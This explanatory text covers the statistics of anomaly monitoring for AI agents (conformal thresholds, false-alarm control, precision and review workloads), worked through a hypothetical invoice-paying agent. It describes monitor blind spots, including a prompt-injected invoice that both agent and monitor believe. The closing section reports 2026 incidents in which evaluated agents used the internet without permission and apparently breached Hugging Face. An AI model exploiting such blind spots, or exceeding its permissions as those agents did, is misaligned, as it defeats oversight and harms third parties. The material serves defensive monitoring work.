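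Nalisnick and colleagues thought the models were capturing simple visual statistics instead of what the pictures showed. They also showed that, for one type of model, the problem would remain whatever parameter values training produced.

Researchers then disagreed about the cause. One explanation is that when each example consists of thousands of measurements, the points of highest density can be very unlike typical examples. In a bell curve with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all of the data lies far from it. This suggests flagging pictures whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. Le Lan and Dinh show that this test also depends on how the pictures are encoded.

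Lily Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead blamed errors in the models' estimates. They argued that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, so a correct model would have separated them, and that even small errors can cause a failure. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of the first claim, because adding the slightest random noise to either collection would make every picture possible in both. Both explanations can be partly right, since a model can contain errors and also be given a task that a perfect model could not do.

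*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a distribution mismatch within SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. This is a reason for caution about comparisons that use SVHN, but the wider argument about densities does not depend on one dataset.

Later methods do better by adding information about what is abnormal. Some compare the model's density with the output of a general-purpose image compressor, to correct for the tendency of simple pictures to get high densities. Others train on examples of anomalies. Scores based on improbable sequences of actions probably need such information too, because an agent stuck in a loop, making the same common call 500 times, could have a lower average surprise than one doing ordinary work.

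### When normal data are enough

In out-of-distribution detection, a closely related task in machine learning, an algorithm sees only normal examples and must then separate normal from abnormal ones in a mixture. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when any algorithm can succeed at this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends this work and also covers AUROC.

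Their definition of success starts with a family of possible situations, each consisting of a normal distribution and an abnormal one. The task is learnable if a single algorithm satisfies

E[*R*(chosen rule) − *R*(best available rule)] ≤ ε(*n*)

in every situation in the family, with ε(*n*) falling to zero as the number of normal examples grows. *R* is the expected error on the mixture, which includes both false alarms and missed anomalies.

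If the family includes every possible situation, no algorithm can do this. The obstacle is overlap between normal and abnormal behaviour. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires the following condition for every share α of abnormal examples:

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest false alarm rate + α × lowest miss rate

In other words, a single rule must be able to achieve both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. No rule can do this when the invoice agent pays an unverified account using the usual tool calls, because avoiding all false alarms means never flagging that pattern, while avoiding all misses means always flagging it. The best compromise depends on how common such payments are, which cannot be estimated from normal sessions.

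Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even when normal and abnormal examples never overlap. Their result covers families of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way. In ordinary classification, where the algorithm sees labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learning. With only normal examples, the algorithm has no way to determine whether the gaps between them would contain more normal work or violations.

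They also find conditions under which learning is possible:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** There must be no overlap, and the algorithm must be free to choose almost any rule.
- **A finite number of possible normal distributions.** For each one, a single rule must come close to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, whichever abnormal distribution accompanies it.
- **A gap between normal and abnormal examples.** If the gap is larger than some fixed distance and the inputs lie within a bounded region, measuring the distance to the nearest normal examples works with enough data.

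To apply the first condition to the invoice agent, suppose the monitor accepts every pattern in the reference data and flags the rest. If violations never share a pattern with permitted work, the monitor catches every violation and its false alarm rate is exactly the missing mass. If the number of possible patterns is finite, this rate falls towards zero as the builders collect more sessions, but that number can be very large. Using only its five usual tools, the agent could produce about 12 million patterns of up to ten calls. The Good–Turing estimate is more informative than the theorem here, because it puts the false alarm rate after 10,000 sessions at about 3%.

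Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, make the negative result stronger. They show that a lack of overlap may not be enough even if the algorithm can choose any rule and can keep collecting examples until it decides to stop. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. However, learning becomes possible in several cases if the required number of examples can differ from one situation to another:

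| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Can one limit on the number of examples cover every situation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| Either the normal or the abnormal density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The normal region is convex, and normal data have a density | Yes | No |

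(A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts a point only if it is normal in every situation consistent with the data. If we assume a gap of τ between normal and abnormal points, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a normal example and flags the rest. The false alarm rate is then the missing mass for a radius of τ, so the builders could estimate it by counting isolated reference sessions.

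These theorems require an algorithm to work in the worst situation that the assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data and common tests are easier than that. This may be true of photographs, but it is less reassuring for an agent that handles money, because a fraudster who knows what ordinary invoices look like can make a false one resemble them. The builders can sometimes make false invoices distinguishable again by adding a feature, such as whether anyone has verified the account, but they can't learn which feature to add from normal sessions alone.

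### The closed-world objection

The security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had made a similar point from practical experience in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find anomalies in network traffic, despite many years of research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter, for instance, learns from both spam and legitimate e-mail, whereas an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity.

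A detector that treats anything unlike its normal examples as an attack assumes that those examples cover all normal activity. This is called the closed-world assumption. Sommer and Paxson argued that it fails on real networks because ordinary traffic varies enormously and much of what a detector has never seen is harmless. The invoice agent's 150 new patterns a day are a small version of the same problem.

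One reply is that the assumption does less damage when the task is narrow and well described. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow and be clear about which attacks it should find. Forrest and colleagues' tests on a Unix mail program support this, since a program with one job soon starts to repeat itself, while a general office assistant that can write code, book flights and answer e-mail may not.

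The builders can use the Good–Turing estimate to check how narrow each task really is. Suppose they divide the reference data into routine payments and everything else, and no pattern occurs in both groups:

| Type of work | Reference sessions | Patterns that occur once | Estimated missing mass | New patterns per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payments | 9,000 | 50 | 0.6% | 25 |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 125 |

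Here, the model of routine payments is nearly complete, and a reviewer could check all 25 new patterns each day, though some would be harmless. For corrections, refunds and other rare work, a quarter of sessions are new, so novelty is weak evidence that anything is wrong. The company would do better to write rules for that work, or to require a person's approval before the agent moves money.

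## Setting the alarm threshold

Once the monitor can score sessions, its builders have to choose the threshold *t*. In calibration, the company decides how many false alarms it can tolerate, and the builders use the calibration sessions to find the threshold that gives about that many. For the invoice agent, we assume that the company can tolerate 25 a day, or 0.5% of 5,000 sessions. A common shortcut, which *FourStat* (2026) lists among several schemes for time series, is to set the threshold at the average score plus a fixed number of standard deviations. But without knowing how the scores are distributed, the builders can't tell how often permitted sessions will exceed that threshold.

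### Conformal p-values

The standard method turns each score into a conformal p-value:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *A*(*f*(*x*))) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n*, the number of calibration sessions, is 1,999. If three of them score at least as high as the new session, its p-value is 4/2,000, or 0.002. A small p-value means few normal sessions look as strange as this one, but the p-value is not the probability that the session is permitted.

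Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study what these p-values guarantee. The basic guarantee is that a permitted session gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, and the proof needs only exchangeability. Rank the new session's score together with the 1,999 calibration scores, from highest to lowest. If the new session is permitted and exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,000 places. Its p-value is its place divided by 2,000, so for any whole number *k* up to 2,000,

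P(*p* ≤ *k*/2,000) = *k*/2,000

When scores tie, the formula ranks the new session as the least anomalous of the tied sessions. This can only raise the p-value, so false alarms become rarer. The proof holds for any scoring rule that the builders fix before they look at the calibration scores.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new session itself, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Without it, a session that scored higher than every calibration session would have a p-value of zero, even though one permitted session in 2,000 will do this by chance.

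To get 25 false alarms a day, the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.005 or less. This happens when fewer than ten calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one, so *t* is the tenth-highest calibration score.

### Variation between calibration sets

The figure of 25 is an average over all the calibration sets the builders might have drawn. They have only one set, and its tenth-highest score may be unusually low or high.

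To see how much this matters, replace each calibration score with the share of permitted sessions that would score higher. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the monitor's true false alarm rate is the tenth smallest of the 1,999 shares. For that rate to equal *u*, nine shares must fall below *u*, one at *u* and 1,989 above it. Its probability density is therefore proportional to

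*u*⁹(1 − *u*)¹⁹⁸⁹

The false-alarm rate depends on the calibration set and follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 1,990. Its average is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, and 95% of the distribution lies between about 0.24% and 0.85%. At 5,000 sessions a day, that range corresponds to an average of 12 to 43 false alarms a day. A company with an unlucky calibration set would average 43 a day for as long as it kept the threshold.

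The company can guard against an unlucky calibration set with a stricter threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds that keep the false alarm rate within its limit on average with thresholds that do so for all but a small share of calibration sets. For the invoice agent, raising an alarm only at 0.0025 or less would make the company 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.5%. It would then average 12.5 false alarms a day, but the monitor would miss some violations that the looser threshold would catch.

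### Why new patterns may never raise an alarm

Suppose the monitor gives the same top score to every pattern of tool calls that is absent from the reference data. The missing mass is about 3%, so about 60 of the 1,999 calibration sessions have this score. When the agent steals the payroll file using a new pattern, the p-value is

(1 + 60)/2,000 = 0.0305

This is well above 0.005, so the monitor raises no alarm. No other session can score higher, so the monitor never raises an alarm. It still satisfies the guarantee, because its false alarm rate is zero. To catch the theft, the company would have to raise the threshold to 0.0305, which would cause about 150 false alarms a day.

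*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in language models used to detect unwanted e-mail. The researchers calibrated each model on 2,000 legitimate messages and aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many messages tied. A threshold chosen on separate validation data caught 88.7% of unwanted messages but had a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The conformal threshold caught 56.4%, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Any target between 0.1% and 1% gave the same result, because no available threshold produced a rate in between. BERT, an older model that the researchers had trained for the task, gave 1,176 different scores, and calibration barely reduced the share of unwanted messages it caught.

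A finer score can help. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, averaging three answers instead of using one raised the detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, with almost the same false alarm rate. But a finer score must also rank violations above harmless novelty. Breaking ties with the earlier score based on pairs of tool calls would rank the harmless yen payment above the payroll theft.

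The builders could also break ties at random. If *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, a session with a new pattern gets a p-value of 61*U*/2,000 and raises an alarm about 16% of the time. The company would get its 25 false alarms a day, and the theft would have the same 16% chance of raising an alarm as a harmless new task. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that the p-values stay valid if each session gets an independent random number. They also show that giving the most favourable numbers to the highest scores can break this guarantee. Random tie-breaking is also hard to defend to an auditor, since the same session could raise an alarm on one run and not on the next.

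### What the guarantee does not cover

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects anything. A monitor that scored sessions at random would still produce valid p-values, but it would catch only 0.5% of violations, which for the invoice agent is one every 200 days. A score based on tool calls is even less likely to catch the payment to an unverified account, because that session has the most common pattern of tool calls. Nearly every calibration session scores at least as high, so its p-value is close to 1.

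Schirmer and colleagues' experiments show that the share of bad outputs a monitor catches depends heavily on the score it uses. Their monitor uses a second model to estimate whether a language model's output is still safe as it is being produced. On one collection of harmful outputs, a second model trained for this task caught nearly all of them. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, a general-purpose safety model caught fewer than 80% of the harmful outputs. The false alarm rate stayed within its limit in both cases. In tests on mathematical reasoning with an allowed false alarm rate of about 30%, a specialised checker caught over 90% of wrong solutions. The language model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation to measure, caught about half.

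### Alarms during a session

A monitor that can stop the invoice agent before it pays has to check each step, which gives it several chances to raise a false alarm. If each of five steps had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the rate for the whole session could be as high as 2.5%, or 125 false alarms a day. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this by calibrating on whole trajectories. For the invoice agent, the builders would take each calibration session's highest step score and set the threshold from those 1,999 scores. The 0.5% limit then applies to the whole session, however many times the monitor checks it.

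Another approach is to let evidence build up over many steps. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. It learns simple warning signs from past runs, such as repeating an action and getting an error, and then bets that the signs will keep appearing.

As a simplified example, suppose that at each step of a normal session, whatever happened before, a warning sign appears with a probability of at most 20%. The monitor starts with €1 and multiplies its money by 2.5 when a sign appears and by 0.625 when none does. At exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at €20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the monitor checks after every step. Four signs in a row at the start of a session would trigger it.

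In a test on software bugs, the agent's language model processed 34% less text with Chen and colleagues' monitor, but the monitor also stopped 13.6% of the runs that should have continued. That error rate may be acceptable for this agent, since only about 18% of its solutions were correct without the monitor. At the same rate, the invoice agent's monitor would interrupt about 680 permitted sessions a day.

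### Testing thousands of sessions at once

With an alarm level of 0.005, the company expects about 25 false alarms a day and at most one real one. It might prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to do this. At the end of the day, it sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k*th smallest p-value ≤ *k*α/*m*

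The procedure then flags those *k* sessions. It keeps the average share of false alarms among all alarms at or below α, counting a day without alarms as zero.

For α = 10% and *m* = 5,000, the limit is 0.00002 for one session, 0.00004 for two, and so on. No p-value can be below 0.0005, and the limit first reaches that value at *k* = 25. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 25 sessions have a p-value of 0.0005, or at least 50 have p-values of 0.001 or less, and so on. On a typical day, two or three permitted sessions will score higher than every calibration session by chance. If a single violation also does so, the total is three or four, and the procedure flags none of them.

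Random tie-breaking helps only slightly. It could spread the smallest p-value evenly between 0 and 0.0005, and a lone violation's p-value would then fall below 0.00002 about 4% of the time. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation is not generally a substitute for more calibration data.

All 5,000 p-values depend on the same calibration sessions, so if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new session looks stranger than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets. But the dependence invalidates other methods, such as Fisher's, which combines all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies and assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues' formula implies that, with 5,000 new sessions and 1,999 calibration sessions, a Fisher test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give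 one about 19% of the time.

### Larger calibration sets

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, work out how much calibration data the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs. If *k* violations are distinct enough to detect, the answer is about *m*/(α*k*). For a day with 100 such violations, 500 calibration sessions would be enough, but for one violation the company needs about 50,000. The table shows what the invoice agent's builders would gain from different numbers of calibration sessions, assuming no ties:

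| Calibration sessions | Smallest p-value | Sessions with that p-value needed for Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | False alarms a day at 0.005 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.005 | 250 | 1 to 92 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 25 | 12 to 43 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 5 | 19 to 32 |
| 49,999 | 0.00002 | 1 | 22 to 28 |

The agent produces 50,000 sessions in ten days, so collecting them is easy. However, the company has to assume that normal behaviour stays the same during and after the collection period. It also has to assume that the sessions are free of violations, but at one violation a day they would contain about ten. If reviewers missed a single payroll theft among them, the next theft with the same score would have a p-value of at least 0.00004, and the procedure could no longer flag it alone.

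More calibration data also doesn't remove ties. If 3% of sessions have new patterns, about 1,500 of the 49,999 calibration sessions share the top score, and the next session with a new pattern still gets a p-value of about 0.03. The builders would do better to add some of the extra sessions to the reference data, which would reduce the missing mass.

### Fitting the tail

Extreme-value methods estimate how often scores will exceed levels that few or no calibration sessions have reached. The builders choose a high starting level, *u*, and look at how far the scores above it exceed it. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) applies to sensor data, these excesses are likely to follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape γ, which determines how slowly the tail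 thins out. For a target false alarm rate *q*, the threshold is

*t* = *u* + (σ/γ)[(*qn*/*N*ᵤ)^(−γ) − 1]

where *N*ᵤ is the number of calibration scores above *u*. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows a recommendation to start at the level that 98% of scores fall below and to choose *q* between 0.001 and 0.00001.

The invoice agent's builders would have only 40 scores above that level. Suppose they want a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, or one every two days, and estimate γ as zero. The formula then becomes *t* = *u* + σ ln(*N*ᵤ/*qn*), which puts the threshold 5.3σ above *u*. But with 40 scores, the true γ could easily be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, so the right threshold could be from 2.7σ to 13σ above *u*. If γ is 0.3, the monitor will raise about four false alarms a day, eight times as many as intended.

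Lowering *u* gives more scores to fit, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) warns that it also brings in scores from outside the tail, which biases the fit. The method therefore replaces the conformal guarantee with an assumption about the shape of the tail, where there is least data to check it. Smoothing the calibration scores into a continuous curve does the same. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach offer smoothing as an option in their software, but say in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that using it removes the guarantee of false-alarm control.

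A tail fit is impossible if every new pattern gets the same top score. More than 2% of the calibration sessions have that score, so the starting level is the top score, and there are no higher scores to fit.

### Separate thresholds by task

A single threshold limits the false alarm rate across all permitted sessions, but most of the false alarms could still fall on one kind of work. For example, all 25 a day could come from refund sessions. Comparing each session only with calibration sessions from its own group addresses this. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general version, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, which gives each group its own threshold and guarantee. The proof applies the same ranking argument within each group. *GridAnchor*, a 2026 system for electricity grids, uses this kind of calibration to check claims that AI agents make to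 one another.

Grouping can solve the problem of new patterns for some of the invoice agent's work. Suppose the calibration data, like the reference data, consist of 90% routine payments and 10% everything else:

| Type of work | Calibration sessions | With new patterns | p-value of a new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payments | 1,799 | 10 | 11/1,800 = 0.006 |
| Everything else | 200 | 50 | 51/201 = 0.25 |

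If the company sets the alarm level for routine payments at 1%, every new pattern in that group raises an alarm, so the monitor would catch a payroll theft during a routine payment. With 4,500 sessions a day in the group, the company should expect at most 45 false alarms a day on average, about 25 of them from new patterns. For other work, the monitor is still useless at any tolerable alarm level.

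The monitor has to choose the group based on the agent's assignment, not its actions. Otherwise it might put the theft in "everything else" because the theft doesn't look like a routine payment, and would then miss it.

An alarm level of 0.5% also requires at least 199 calibration sessions in each group, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.5%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) analyses survey data in which the smallest group had 32 calibration examples, so no p-value from that group can be below 3%. Calibrating by group also assumes that old and new sessions are exchangeable within each group. This is in one way a weaker assumption than before, because the guarantee for each group still holds if the overall mix of work changes.

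### Violations in the calibration data

The calibration data may contain violations that reviewers missed. If one session in 5,000 is a violation, the 1,999 calibration sessions have a 33% chance of containing at least one. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes alarms too rare. If one violation has the highest calibration score, the tenth-highest score overall is only the ninth-highest among permitted sessions. The average false alarm rate then falls from 0.5% to 0.45%, and the monitor becomes slightly less likely to catch the next violation. If the violation scores low, as with a payment to an unverified account, the false alarm rate rises by less than 0.001 percentage points.

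Heavier contamination of the calibration data does more damage. Bashari and colleagues tested image detectors with a target false alarm rate of 1%, using calibration images of which 5% were anomalies. The actual false alarm rate was 0.4%, and clean calibration data would have nearly doubled the detection rate. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the calibration images, which included some normal ones, raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%.

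The researchers' solution was to have someone check the 50 highest-scoring calibration images and delete only the confirmed anomalies. This recovered most of the lost detection and kept the false alarm rate at 0.8%. Checking 50 random images and calibrating only on the normal ones among them was useless, because a set that small cannot produce a p-value of 1% or less. The invoice agent's reviewers could check the 50 highest-scoring calibration sessions the same way. Bashari and colleagues' theorem would cover only the first ten sessions at an alarm level of 0.5%, but in their experiments the false alarm rate stayed within target even when they checked more examples than it covers.

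## Reviewing alarms

The invoice agent's monitor raises about 25 false alarms a day at the threshold the company chose, and somebody has to read them. To judge whether reviewing alarms is worth someone's time, the company needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real. We now assume that the builders have improved the features and the score enough for the monitor to catch 80% of violations. A monitor that used only patterns of tool calls would catch far fewer.

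### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a session is a violation, given that it has raised an alarm. This is the monitor's precision:

P(violation | alarm) = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. For the invoice agent, this gives

(0.0002 × 0.8) / (0.0002 × 0.8 + 0.9998 × 0.005) ≈ 0.031

Counting sessions gives the same answer. On an average day, the 4,999 permitted sessions produce 25 false alarms and the one violation produces 0.8 real alarms, so about 3% of the 25.8 alarms are real. At 20 minutes each, they take 8.6 hours to review, which is a full working day for one person.

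The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a violation from 0.02% to 3.1%, a factor of 155. But a manager who hears that the false alarm rate is 0.5% may well conclude that 99.5% of alarms are real, when only 3.1% are.

That mistake is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake greatly outnumber the sick.

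Axelsson then imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. He concludes that the main limit on a detector's usefulness is its false alarm rate rather than its ability to recognise intrusions.

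The invoice agent's numbers support this. If the monitor caught every violation, precision would rise only from 3.1% to 3.8%. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 6.0%. The table shows what lower false alarm rates would achieve if the detection rate stayed at 80%:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 3.1% | 8.6 hours |
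| 0.1% | 5 | 14% | 1.9 hours |
| 0.016% | 0.8 | 50% | 32 minutes |
| 0.002% | 0.1 | 89% | 18 minutes |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250. To set a conformal threshold that strict, the builders would need about 6,250 calibration sessions instead of 1,999. A stricter threshold would also miss more violations, so the detection rate would fall below 80%.

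Precision also depends on the base rate of violations, which nobody knows. If the agent committed one violation a year instead of one a day, only about one alarm in 11,400 would flag a real violation. Reviewers would spend about 3,800 hours reading alarms for each violation they found.

### Reviewers who stop believing alarms

The calculation assumes that the reviewer reads the 31st false alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this. He knew of no experiments on people who review intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He also cited a 1948 source that advises intruders to tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, when the guards are more accustomed to false alarms.

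Reviewers can make the work less discouraging by finding out why false alarms occur. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false alarms deserve the same depth of analysis as real ones. Suppose ten of the invoice agent's 25 daily false alarms come from customs bills in yen. If the reviewer records this and the builders update the monitor to recognise them, precision rises to 5.1% and review time falls to 5.3 hours. But the builders have to define the exception narrowly, or a fraudster could use a false customs bill to avoid an alarm.

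### Flagged sessions at Snowflake

Figures from companies that monitor AI agents are scarce. Snowflake published some in 2026, from a review of 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in the company's own internal data:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

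Even if every unresolved case turned out to be real, precision would be only 8%. Much of the authorised work looked dangerous because it involved the same operations as an attack, such as when engineers checked permissions or reviewed the company's defences. Reviewers found that neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

The 3.4% is close to the invoice agent's 3.1% only by coincidence, since Snowflake's detector looks for people using agents for cyberattacks and similar misuse, while the invoice agent's monitor looks for unusual sessions. Snowflake warns that its figures do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied conservative criteria. We can't calculate a false alarm rate, because the company doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined, or a detection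 rate, because the review covered only flagged sessions. The figures do show that a detector can read an agent's whole trajectory and still flag mostly legitimate work.

Snowflake separately cites 98.2% accuracy for the fast models it plans to use. Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, and it is a poor measure of performance when violations are rare. A monitor for the invoice agent would be 99.98% accurate even if it never raised an alarm.

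### Adding a language model

A language model can reduce the reviewer's work by reading the flagged sessions first. The statistical monitor scores every session, the language model examines the unusual ones, and a person sees only those that still look suspicious.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, uses the first two of these steps and sends its findings to a dashboard for security staff to review. Help Net Security reports that the system assigned a 95% probability to its finding about the agent that retrieved a shop's whole catalogue. Reviewers should not assume that such a probability is accurate. If it is, about 95 of every 100 findings with that score should turn out to be correct, and a company can check this only by recording its reviewers' conclusions.

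OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents uses a language model as its first stage. When the company described the monitor in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking was reading 99.9% of internal coding sessions, so sessions were not selected by a statistical score. The monitor had access to the full conversation, the agent's tool calls and its reasoning. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

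For the invoice agent, suppose the language model dismisses 90% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real ones. The reviewer then receives 2.5 false alarms and 0.72 real ones a day. Precision rises from 3.1% to 22%, and review takes about an hour instead of a full day. But the share of violations that reach the reviewer falls from 80% to 72%.

The company could use some of the time saved to lower the statistical threshold. Suppose this raises the false alarm rate to 3% and the detection rate to 95%. The language model then reads about 150 false alarms a day and passes 15 of them to the reviewer. The reviewer spends 5.3 hours a day on alarms, still less than without the language model, and 86% of violations reach a person.

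### When both stages share a blind spot

These figures assume that the language model makes its mistakes independently of the rest of the system. Suppose half of the violations occur because an invoice contains the sentence "this payment has already been approved" and the agent believes it. A language model that reads the session may believe it too, especially if it is the same model that runs the agent. The table compares this case with the others:

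| Review process | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor only | 0.80 | 25 | 3.1% | 8.6 hours |
| With a language model | 0.72 | 2.5 | 22% | 1.1 hours |
| With a language model and a lower threshold | 0.86 | 15 | 5.4% | 5.3 hours |
| With a language model that believes the invoices | 0.36 | 2.5 | 13% | 1.0 hour |

In the last case, only 36% of violations reach a person. The reviewer may not notice the missed violations, since the workload is light and precision is four times what it was without the language model. A person can guard against this by reading a random sample of the alarms that the language model dismissed. Reading three a day would take an hour and reveal a missed violation about every 17 days.

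The statistical monitor and the language model can also miss the same violations. The monitor misses 0.2 violations a day, and a language model that reads only flagged sessions cannot catch them. The company could have it read every session, as OpenAI does. If the language model catches 90% of violations and its misses are independent of the monitor's, the two together miss only 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days. But if one violation in ten is a payment to an unverified account and the log omits account numbers, neither stage can detect these payments. If these are the only violations the language model misses, the two stages together miss one every ten days, five times as many as if their misses were independent. A different language model would not help, because the log would still lack the account numbers.

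Having the language model read every session would also create more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the sessions that the statistical monitor had passed, the reviewer would receive about 25 more false alarms a day.

OpenAI partly addresses the risk of shared mistakes by running several monitors on each session, including older models. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Models from the same company may have been trained on similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

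### Combining weak signals

A reviewer who sees one alarm at a time can also miss a pattern across several alarms. For example, the odds that one of the invoice agent's sessions is a violation start at 1 to 4,999. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as likely in a violating session as in a permitted one. By Bayes' theorem, one such sign raises the probability of a violation to only 0.2%, but four independent signs of this strength multiply the odds by 10,000 and raise the probability to 67%.

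The signs need to be independent of each other. If all four appear whenever the agent corrects last year's accounts, the reviewer learns little more from seeing all four than from seeing one. The best combinations come from records that would not usually show anomalies at the same time, such as the agent's tool calls and the bank's list of newly added accounts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this approach with detecting the July intrusion. A language model sorted through the company's security records to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the correlation between signals exposed the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a later account in which Hugging Face says it had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems. The agents' many failed attempts had hidden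 the successful ones.

Detection did not immediately lead to a response, however. Anzenna, a security vendor, reports in *the agent was cheating on a test* that Hugging Face's system correctly combined the signals from the weekend intrusion but did not raise the alarm's priority, so nobody on call received it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

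### The alarms of June and July 2026

OpenAI had its own alarms before and after the intrusion. Its agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. The table combines the dates given by OpenAI and Hugging Face:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in an unplanned way and using the internet without permission. | OpenAI does not report one. |
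| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity in OpenAI's research environment. | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after an internal service failed. | Responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
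| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's system connected many weak signals. | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual activity involving accounts and permissions. | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that it had preserved as evidence. | The two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved. |

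OpenAI learned about the intrusion at Hugging Face from the public disclosure. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Even the alarm on 19 July did not indicate a connection to the intrusion. OpenAI made the connection after it told Hugging Face which credentials it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company's alarms had been enough to establish what had happened.

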